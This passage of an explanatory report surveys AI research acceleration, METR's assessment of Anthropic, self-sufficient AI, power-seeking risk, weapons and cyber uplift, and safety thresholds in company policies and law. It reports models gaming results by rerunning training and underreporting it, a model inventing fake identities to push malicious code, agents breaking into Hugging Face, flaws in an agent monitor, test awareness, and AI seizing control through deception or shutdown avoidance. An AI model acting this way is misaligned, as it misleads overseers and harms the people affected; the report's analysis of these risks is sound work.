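The table shows the result if the first doubling takes 12 months.

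| Returns *r* | Time compared with the last doubling | First four doublings, in months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | About 2.6 years |
| 1 | The same | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 4 years |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 12, 24, 48, 96 | 15 years |

Even when AI does all the work, progress speeds up only if *r* is above 1, and it slows down if *r* is below 1. With *r* = 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in about 41 months. That is impossible, so *r* would have to fall at some point, but perhaps not until AI was far more capable than people.

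The main objection to the model is that research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour. If a fifth of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments that AI cannot speed up, the project can never go more than five times as fast. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) accept in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that limits on computing power could dampen the feedback, but they find at least some speed-up plausible.

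### Less understanding and less time

A July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) identified two ways faster research could lead to harm, as reported in *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026). First, researchers who do less of the work may understand and control it less, so they could miss a model's dangerous behaviour. Second, everyone, including governments, would have less time to respond to each new ability.

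In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, illustrates the first problem with a hypothetical method that keeps a model's aims as intended with 99.9% accuracy. If each model trains the next and nobody corrects the accumulating errors, accuracy falls to about 95% after 50 generations and 61% after 500.

Automation could also make supervision easier. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that AI systems leave much more detailed records than people do, and that a company can monitor them constantly, which employees would not accept. However, the monitoring has to work, and METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in the system that OpenAI used until July 2026 to monitor its internal agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

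### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on whether the feedback has begun comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

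The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave an estimate of 1.4.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. On the central estimate, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its earlier pace without AI's contribution, and AI multiplied that pace by about 1.6. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

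The estimate has two serious weaknesses. First, the index may not have equal intervals, so Lewis's objection to claims about the speed of progress applies here too. Second, Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement, and METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations".

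Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, draws an alarming conclusion from it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the findings in much the same way. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

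But a doubling of the pace does not show that *r* is above 1. The model assumes that AI already does all the research, while Anthropic still relies on people for crucial parts. In the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) quote METR's finding that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. Research can speed up for a while because AI takes over more of the easier tasks, even if the feedback would later fade.

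Anthropic described its progress in stronger terms in June, when it said that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about the direction of its work, according to The Decoder. The two descriptions can both be true, because a few decisions can matter more than all the rest.

Asking researchers how much AI helps them is less reliable. In a May survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast but estimated that the value of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR's staff gave lower estimates of value than any other group, perhaps because they knew how badly people had misjudged such gains before. An experiment would be better evidence, but METR (2026) found that many developers would no longer take part in one if it meant working without AI, so its experimental results probably understate how useful AI was.

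### Tests of research ability

Clark bases his case on public tests. In one, the original task was to speed up the training of a small language model. A person would need four to eight hours to make the training four times as fast. Anthropic's models sped it up by an average of 2.9 times in May 2025 and 52 times in April 2026. On another test, of improving small models after their initial training, the best AI systems scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for human researchers.

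Clark concludes that AI can already automate much of AI engineering, and perhaps all of it. He doubts that it can yet invent radical new ideas, but thinks it may not need to, because most progress comes from enlarging systems and fixing whatever breaks. He sees at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor without human involvement.

Epoch AI directly tested whether AI models can invent a training method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The researchers chose a recent human-invented method that two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen. They gave each model 3,000 hours of processor time and asked it to invent its own. Sol's method produced 15% of the human method's gain, after adjustment for its slower training. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

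Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model). It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. A company that received such reports would have to check every result, which would cancel much of the time saved.

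GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the human method, did better but could not match it. Owen and Bye take this as a sign that models have trouble both coming up with ideas and carrying them out. However, the test used only one unusually successful invention, which most human researchers with the same budget might also have failed to match.

Models do much better when people have already designed the research. On CORE-Bench, a test that Clark cites, an agent gets the code behind a published paper and has to install the necessary software, run the code and answer questions about the results. When researchers introduced the test in September 2024, the best system scored about 21.5% on the hardest tasks. In December 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 scored 95.5%, and one of the researchers declared the test solved.

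The two results are compatible because CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can repeat work that people have finished, whereas Epoch AI's test covers everything from the first idea to the final report. CRUX, a Princeton project described in *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), also tests whole projects, and its researchers recorded their predictions before the agents started. The original human authors judged the agents' papers and rejected them. So far, AI does better on single steps than on complete projects. Kinniment and colleagues warn that research-related abilities are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

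### Explosion or plateau

The experts at CSET's workshop mostly fell into two camps. One expected AI to do more and more of the research, until progress was ten, then a hundred, then a thousand times as fast as with people alone. This camp thought tasks that are hard to automate would cause only brief delays, because faster progress would soon overcome them.

The other camp expected a plateau. The difficulty of finding improvements might grow faster than AI labour, as in the model with *r* below 1. Or people might remain essential for some tasks, such as planning whole research programmes, which would limit the overall speed. Workshop participants also considered a less gloomy possibility, in which automation keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do. Research could then go very fast with people still central to it.

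Toner and colleagues doubt that evidence will settle this in advance, because each camp can explain away evidence for the other's view. When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, one camp saw a basic weakness, while the other blamed poor software tools that developers would soon replace. When AI automates another task, the second camp takes it as a sign that progress will continue, while the first suspects that the task was unusually easy to define and check.

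Even so, participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and worth preparing for. Useful warning signs include the share of computing spent on experiments that AI designed, and the gap between a company's best internal model and its best public one. Most of this information is secret, so outsiders might learn of an important change months late. According to Chan and Huamani, METR found that Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 understated the acceleration under way. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low.

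The experts also disagreed about what would follow if AI research became fully automatic. Some thought a system that could do all of that research would be good at almost everything. Others thought AI would still need large amounts of data from each new field, or slow trial and error in the physical world. This disagreement matters most for milestones that involve factories and robots.

### AI that could survive without people

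Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, with their machines and power supply, that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every person suddenly died. According to Planned Obsolescence, robots would have to maintain power stations and data centres, mine quartz, turn it into silicon and make chips from it. Eventually the AI systems would have to find new materials and sources of energy, which would require scientific discoveries. Self-sufficiency is close to what Cotra calls adequacy in AI production.

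An AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would also destroy itself. But AI systems could take control while still depending on people, by paying, deceiving or threatening them, so Cotra warns against waiting for self-sufficiency before taking precautions.

She thinks it might arrive within five years and probably will within ten. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10% to 20% chance of never. They debate the difference in Cotra and Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*

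Lee first argues that physical technology spreads slowly. Six years earlier, he had written that small delivery robots seemed about to appear everywhere. They worked well, but they are still uncommon. Humanoid robots face bigger problems, because they lack hands as sensitive as a person's and bodies that last for decades with little repair. Lee thinks getting from a good prototype to the hundreds of millions of cheap, reliable robots that an industrial economy needs would take another 10 to 20 years.

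Cotra replies that robots are held back more by their "brains" than by their bodies, and that AI is improving quickly. She also suggests a different route, in which very intelligent systems design tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee does not rule this out but thinks it could take decades.

Lee also argues that chipmaking depends on knowledge that nobody has written down. If everyone in the chip industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, he suspects the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra expects companies to train AI on this knowledge because chips are so profitable, and expects future systems to work out the rest by trial and error.

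Lee's case is stronger for the whole economy than for a chip factory. Automating 99% of a job is often cheaper than automating all of it, so companies may keep a person for the rest. Those people would be spread across mines, forests and telephone lines worldwide. Competition would push companies to use fewer people, but not necessarily none.

Progress towards AI self-sufficiency through robots would be easy to see, because companies cannot hide millions of robots. Progress through tiny machines could give much less warning. Cotra suggests tracking how many people the AI industry needs, which she guesses is tens of millions today. The danger would grow well before that number reached zero, because if AI needed only a few thousand people, it might manage with a group it had coerced or won over.

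### Ability, planning and strategic awareness

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, focuses on systems that combine three properties:

- Advanced ability: The system outperforms the best people at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, engineering, military strategy or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: It makes and carries out plans to reach its objectives, using a model of the world.
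- Strategic awareness: That model represents reasonably accurately what it could achieve by gaining and keeping power over people and its surroundings.

These properties could make a badly chosen goal dangerous. Money and computers usually help a system achieve its goal, whatever that goal is, and being switched off stops it from pursuing the goal at all. A system that can plan and understands this has a reason to gain resources and avoid being shut down, even if nobody gave it those aims. Deep Blue planned chess moves very well but knew nothing about the world beyond the board, while GPT-3 could write about power but did not make plans to get it.

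Unlike Aguirre's combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, Carlsmith's combination does not require a system to be good at most human tasks. A system that excelled at strategy but could not do accounts or read music could still qualify. The tool-using agents of late 2026 arguably have all three of Carlsmith's properties to some extent, since they surpass nearly everyone at some research mathematics, plan over many steps and know a great deal about how institutions work. It is unclear whether they use that knowledge well when they plan.

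Carlsmith estimated the risk from such systems by multiplying the probabilities of six steps, including that developers would build them and that people would fail to correct them. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and he later raised it to more than 10%. Expert reviewers of his argument gave estimates from far below 1% to above 75%. Kapoor and Narayanan would dispute the later steps in particular, because they think people can limit a system's power however capable it is.

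This milestone is also the hardest to test. An evaluator can ask a model what it could do with control of a data centre, but a good answer shows only that the model has the knowledge, not that it acts on that knowledge. Clark writes that AI systems can generally tell when someone is testing them, so even a model that acts well in a test may not do so in ordinary use.

### Help with weapons and cyberattacks

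A system can help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network without being general or independent, because the person can do the rest of the work. Even a chatbot with no tools could be dangerous if its advice corrected the mistakes that would otherwise stop an amateur from building a biological weapon.

Developers already treat this as a current problem. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI applied its "High" level of precaution to all three GPT-5.6 models for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risks, but judged that none reached that level in self-improvement. OpenAI applied the "High" level partly as a precaution, so it does not prove that the models would enable an attack.

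The best evidence on practical help with biology is more reassuring, although it concerns older models. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted a core set of biology tasks in a real laboratory. Some could use AI models of the time, while the rest had only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that about 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet-only group, a difference that was not significant.

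Written advice may not have been enough because laboratory work depends on manual skill that is hard to put into words, like the factory knowledge in Lee's argument. But so few people in either group finished that the trial could have detected only a very large effect, and the AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The trial also provides little evidence about people with laboratory training, who might need help with only one difficult step.

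The evidence on cyberattacks is stronger, because a model can carry out a whole attack on a computer, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Bot Mutiny reports that in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 invented fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into accepting malicious code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm. Both incidents happened during tests, so tests can reveal such abilities but can also cause harm if they are not properly isolated.

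Chan, Padarath and colleagues note that a system that finds weaknesses in software can help defenders repair them as well as help attackers exploit them. Greater hacking skill therefore does not necessarily lead to more successful attacks. The outcome depends largely on who gets access to the system first and how quickly people install the repairs. Biological threats have fewer quick remedies, because a vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute than a software update.

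### Which comes first, and which can be tested

The table separates help with weapons from help with cyberattacks, because the evidence for them differs so much.

| Milestone | How early | How well people can test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Help with cyberattacks | Already here | Well, by having models attack isolated computers |
| Help with biological weapons | Possibly here, but the practical effect is uncertain | Only slowly, since laboratory trials take months and models improve meanwhile |
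| AI research automation | Partly here; parity perhaps within a few years | Well for single tasks, poorly for whole projects, and the best data are inside companies |
| Ability, planning and strategic awareness | Partly here; nobody knows when the full combination will arrive | Poorly, because a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test |
| Self-sufficient AI | Probably last, with estimates from under ten years to never | Well if it depends on robots and factories, poorly if it depends on new kinds of machine |

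Self-sufficiency through robots, the easiest milestone to observe, would therefore come too late to warn of most of the other dangers. Cyber ability comes early and is fairly easy to test, so it is a good basis for precautions now, but it is a poor indicator of when AI could run its own research.

AI research automation is the most important of these milestones for judging how much time is left, because it could bring the others forward. Cotra's ten-year forecast for self-sufficient AI assumes large gains in general intelligence. A system that did research much faster than people might also become a better planner or hacker. The effect would be weakest where progress depends on physical work. If Lee is right about robots and hidden knowledge, AI could still depend on people for decades even if AI research were fully automated.

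## Thresholds in company policies and law

Companies and governments have mostly attached duties to specific abilities rather than to human-level generality. A milestone that triggers a duty is called a threshold. Between them, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have set thresholds for help with weapons, skill at cyberattacks and automated AI research. None of the three has set one for AGI, or for AI that could survive without people. Laws often start from a cruder measure, the amount of computation used to train a model.

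### What the leading companies have promised

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve developers' policies and lists capability thresholds among their shared elements. The table below covers Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (in effect since July 2026), the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026).

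| Company | Ability | Test | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) | Expert-run and automated tests, then a judgement | Filter dangerous requests, control access, protect the model from theft |
| Anthropic | Replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons (CB-2) | Mostly trials with expert teams, then a judgement | Extend those protections to more uses, advise policymakers |
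| Anthropic | Sabotage by a model that people rely on heavily | Tests of ability and behaviour | Publish an account of the risk |
| Anthropic | Replacing all its researchers, or doubling the pace of AI progress | Internal measures of progress | Log and analyse all critical development work, research stronger security |
| OpenAI | "High" ability in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks or AI self-improvement | Automated tests and expert assessment | Reduce the risk sufficiently before release |
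| OpenAI | "Critical" ability in the same areas | The same | Apply safeguards during development as well |
| Google DeepMind | Critical levels for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research | Early-warning tests, then a wider assessment | Approve a written safety case before broad release |
| Google DeepMind | Lower "tracked" levels in some areas | Assessment in proportion to the risk | Take precautions before the critical level |

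Company policies are vaguest about the tests they will use. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that OpenAI's document does not describe its tests in detail either. Outsiders can therefore learn which abilities concern a company, but usually not what test score would lead it to act.

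Companies can also set similar thresholds at very different levels. Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling of the pace of AI progress. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement includes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months, so a company could pass Anthropic's threshold long before reaching OpenAI's.

Companies do not usually have to stop when a model reaches a threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in its unreleased model Astra. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra the next month. OpenAI's framework allows release if the safeguards are good enough, so the framework's value depends on how strictly the company judges them.

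Companies also take precautions where their policies set no threshold. Anthropic's policy has none for cyberattacks, but the company puts strong cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Fable 5.2 and restricts access to Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Anthropic's thresholds used to have a stricter consequence. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed in 2023 to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

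On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this with a list of what it plans to do regardless of its competitors and a list of what the whole industry should do to keep the risk low. It no longer commits to following the second list if other developers don't. It argues that if one careful developer paused, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

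Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both of which involve a model that crosses its automated-research threshold:

- If it clearly has the lead, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant.
- If every competitor with such a model has strong protections, it will delay until its own are at least as good.

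Neither promise applies when a careless competitor is level with Anthropic, which is when the temptation to cut corners would be greatest. In other cases, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. The argument about competitors is reasonable, but it was just as reasonable in 2023. A promise is most useful when it is hard to keep, and Anthropic's did not last until then.

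### Anthropic's two biology thresholds

Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1, applies to a model that could significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a known weapon. CB-2 concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. The main barrier to developing one is a shortage of people with the necessary expertise. Anthropic thinks there are perhaps a few hundred. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of those people, from designing the weapon to spreading it.

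Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 in the tests and still had several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1.

In November, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of an exercise in which people used the model on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other about rare earths.

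- Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.
- Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5.
- No team's report, with this model or any earlier one, had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- The model cited research that was only superficially relevant, and overestimated how new its small variations on existing work were.

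The model therefore saved the participants a lot of time without supplying the judgement of a top specialist. Because CB-2 is about replacing the specialist, these results support Anthropic's decision, and Mowshowitz agrees with it. He objects that nobody outside the company knows how much higher the numbers would have to be to reach the threshold. He also expects somebody to eventually find a way around the models' recurring failures, which would suddenly make them more capable, and he is not convinced that these tests would catch this in advance.

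That doubt is well founded. When a plan fails because of one or two weak steps, fixing them can make a large difference at once, as in Aguirre's example of the 20-step task. A better harness might be enough, without a new model, as on ARC-AGI-3, and somebody could build one for biology after Anthropic had finished testing the model. The tests are also slow to repeat because they rely heavily on people, as MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out.

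In May 2026, Anthropic also changed the wording of its CB-2 threshold, which had been about assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. In June, Anthropic concluded in *Claude Fable 5* that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but that without safeguards it could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Mythos 5 might well have met the threshold under the earlier wording. The new wording may describe the danger better, but outsiders have reason to be suspicious when a company redefines a threshold just as its models approach it.

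The exact verdict matters less if the company takes precautions early. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with expanded biological safeguards, and extending safeguards to more uses is much of what CB-2 would require.

### A threshold for the pace of progress

Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a number but is no easier to apply. It requires the rate of progress to double. If developers normally use three times as much computing each year and make their methods three times as efficient, the yearly gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate would fit two years of progress into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. Anthropic would also need to find it plausible that automation caused much of the change, and likely that progress would accelerate further.

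Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February. The July version excludes cases where AI does much of the work but other factors keep overall progress steady. Anthropic admits in the policy's list of changes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

On November 9, Anthropic stated that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, while calling the assessment uncertain. The next day, it told US financial regulators that "we have met this threshold", based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is heading. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have counted Mythos 5.2 itself. METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the early-warning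 threshold in July.

More data might not have settled the matter. The range around METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration included a doubling, so the true figure could have been above or below the threshold.

### Counting training operations

The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold that is much easier to check. The law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The developer then has to notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks it poses across the EU, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

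For a language model, a common estimate of the number of operations is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *N* is the number of adjustable numbers and *D* is the number of words and pieces of words in the training text. The 6 is there because each adjustable number takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four when the training program works out how to correct it. GPT-3's 175 billion adjustable numbers and 300 billion pieces of text give about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, or roughly a thirtieth of the EU's threshold.

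Developers can estimate this figure before training starts, because they have to plan how many chips to use and for how long. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second would reach the threshold in 29 days. A regulator can check the figure against records of chip use without testing the model, so the check works even if the model behaves differently during tests.

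But the same amount of computing can produce very different abilities. DeepSeek built R1 on a model that used 37 billion adjustable numbers at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion pieces of text. That took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a third of the threshold, and the later training added comparatively little. Epoch AI puts the original GPT-4 at about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, twice the threshold, yet R1 was far better at mathematics. A count of training operations also excludes the harness and the computing a model uses to work on each question. A small model that specialized in biology could be dangerous and still fall far below the threshold.

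The EU law partly allows for this. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model does not pose these risks, and the Commission can designate a model below it on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users. The number of operations is a sensible basis for choosing which models to examine first, though it is a poor measure of their safety.

California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It requires the largest developers of these models to publish a safety framework and follow it. Thresholds in a company's framework can therefore have legal force, although the company still chooses where to set them.

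### Triggers in the US proposals of 2026

Members of the US Congress have proposed several other triggers, none of which is law.

| Proposal | Trigger | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence, or any of a list of "precursor" traits | A ban on the system |
| MONITOR Act | The planned release of an advanced model | The developer needs approval first |
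| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | The speed at which capabilities grow | The government could require limits on it |

The ban sponsored by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar could apply before people agree that superintelligence has arrived. Its list of traits also suits systems with uneven abilities, because one dangerous trait is enough to trigger the ban. But the list may cover too much. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026) argues that it would apply to systems people already use.

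Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes the other two proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act uses a model's release as its trigger, which is easy to identify. But a company can use a model for its own research long before releasing it, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that would address part of this problem by making a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

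The SAFE AI Act draft faces a measurement problem because a regulator would need a scale with equal intervals to limit how fast capabilities grow, and Lewis argues that none exists. The regulator could instead limit something countable, such as training operations, but developers could still improve their models through better methods.

### AGI in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft

Microsoft's contract with OpenAI attached consequences to AGI. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights only to technology OpenAI developed before AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had been reached. The clause was meant to keep the most powerful systems under the control of OpenAI's non-profit parent, but it also gave OpenAI a financial reason to announce AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it. The leaked definition, based on $100 billion in profit, was at least measurable.

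In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any announcement that OpenAI had achieved AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even after AGI. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel confirmed AGI. In April 2026 the companies stopped tying the payments to AGI as well, and they now run until 2030, up to a fixed total.

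Calendar dates and a sum of money replaced AGI as thresholds in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. The payments to Microsoft therefore did not depend on whether Greg Brockman was right when he said in September 2026 that he thought AGI had arrived.

### Fixed thresholds and continuous monitoring

The main argument for fixed thresholds is that people can agree on them before they know who will bear the burden. A company that decides only after training a valuable model has a strong reason to find the risk acceptable. Thresholds also need less demanding measurement than limits on speed do.

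Anthropic's 2023 policy included a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own. Reaching it would have automatically triggered stricter protections. By October 2024, the company had concluded that the level it had chosen did not justify those protections, and it changed the threshold to trigger more testing instead. It also stopped relying on tests chosen in advance, because they could miss new risks or set off false alarms.

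Continuous monitoring can detect dangers that nobody thought to test for. It can track what agents do inside a company, how much of the research they carry out and whether protections work. METR relied on this kind of evidence in its assessment of Anthropic. Anthropic now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) describes in detail how the company monitors its own use of AI. The report lists as one limitation the possibility that relevant abilities "might change suddenly with scale", which is close to Mowshowitz's worry.

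However, monitoring does not oblige anyone to act. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision on each risk report. Outsiders also see only what the company releases, as the redactions in METR's assessment showed.

Monitoring is therefore better than a threshold at finding a danger, but worse at forcing a response. A rule can use both by putting the burden of proof on the developer, so that precautions begin when the evidence can no longer rule out a dangerous ability. OpenAI used roughly this standard for Astra's cyber skills in August. Anthropic had done something similar for AI research in February. It judged Claude Opus 4.6 to be below the threshold, but published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model because it was becoming harder to be sure. This approach will sometimes impose precautions on a harmless model, but nobody has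 to identify exactly when a model becomes dangerous.
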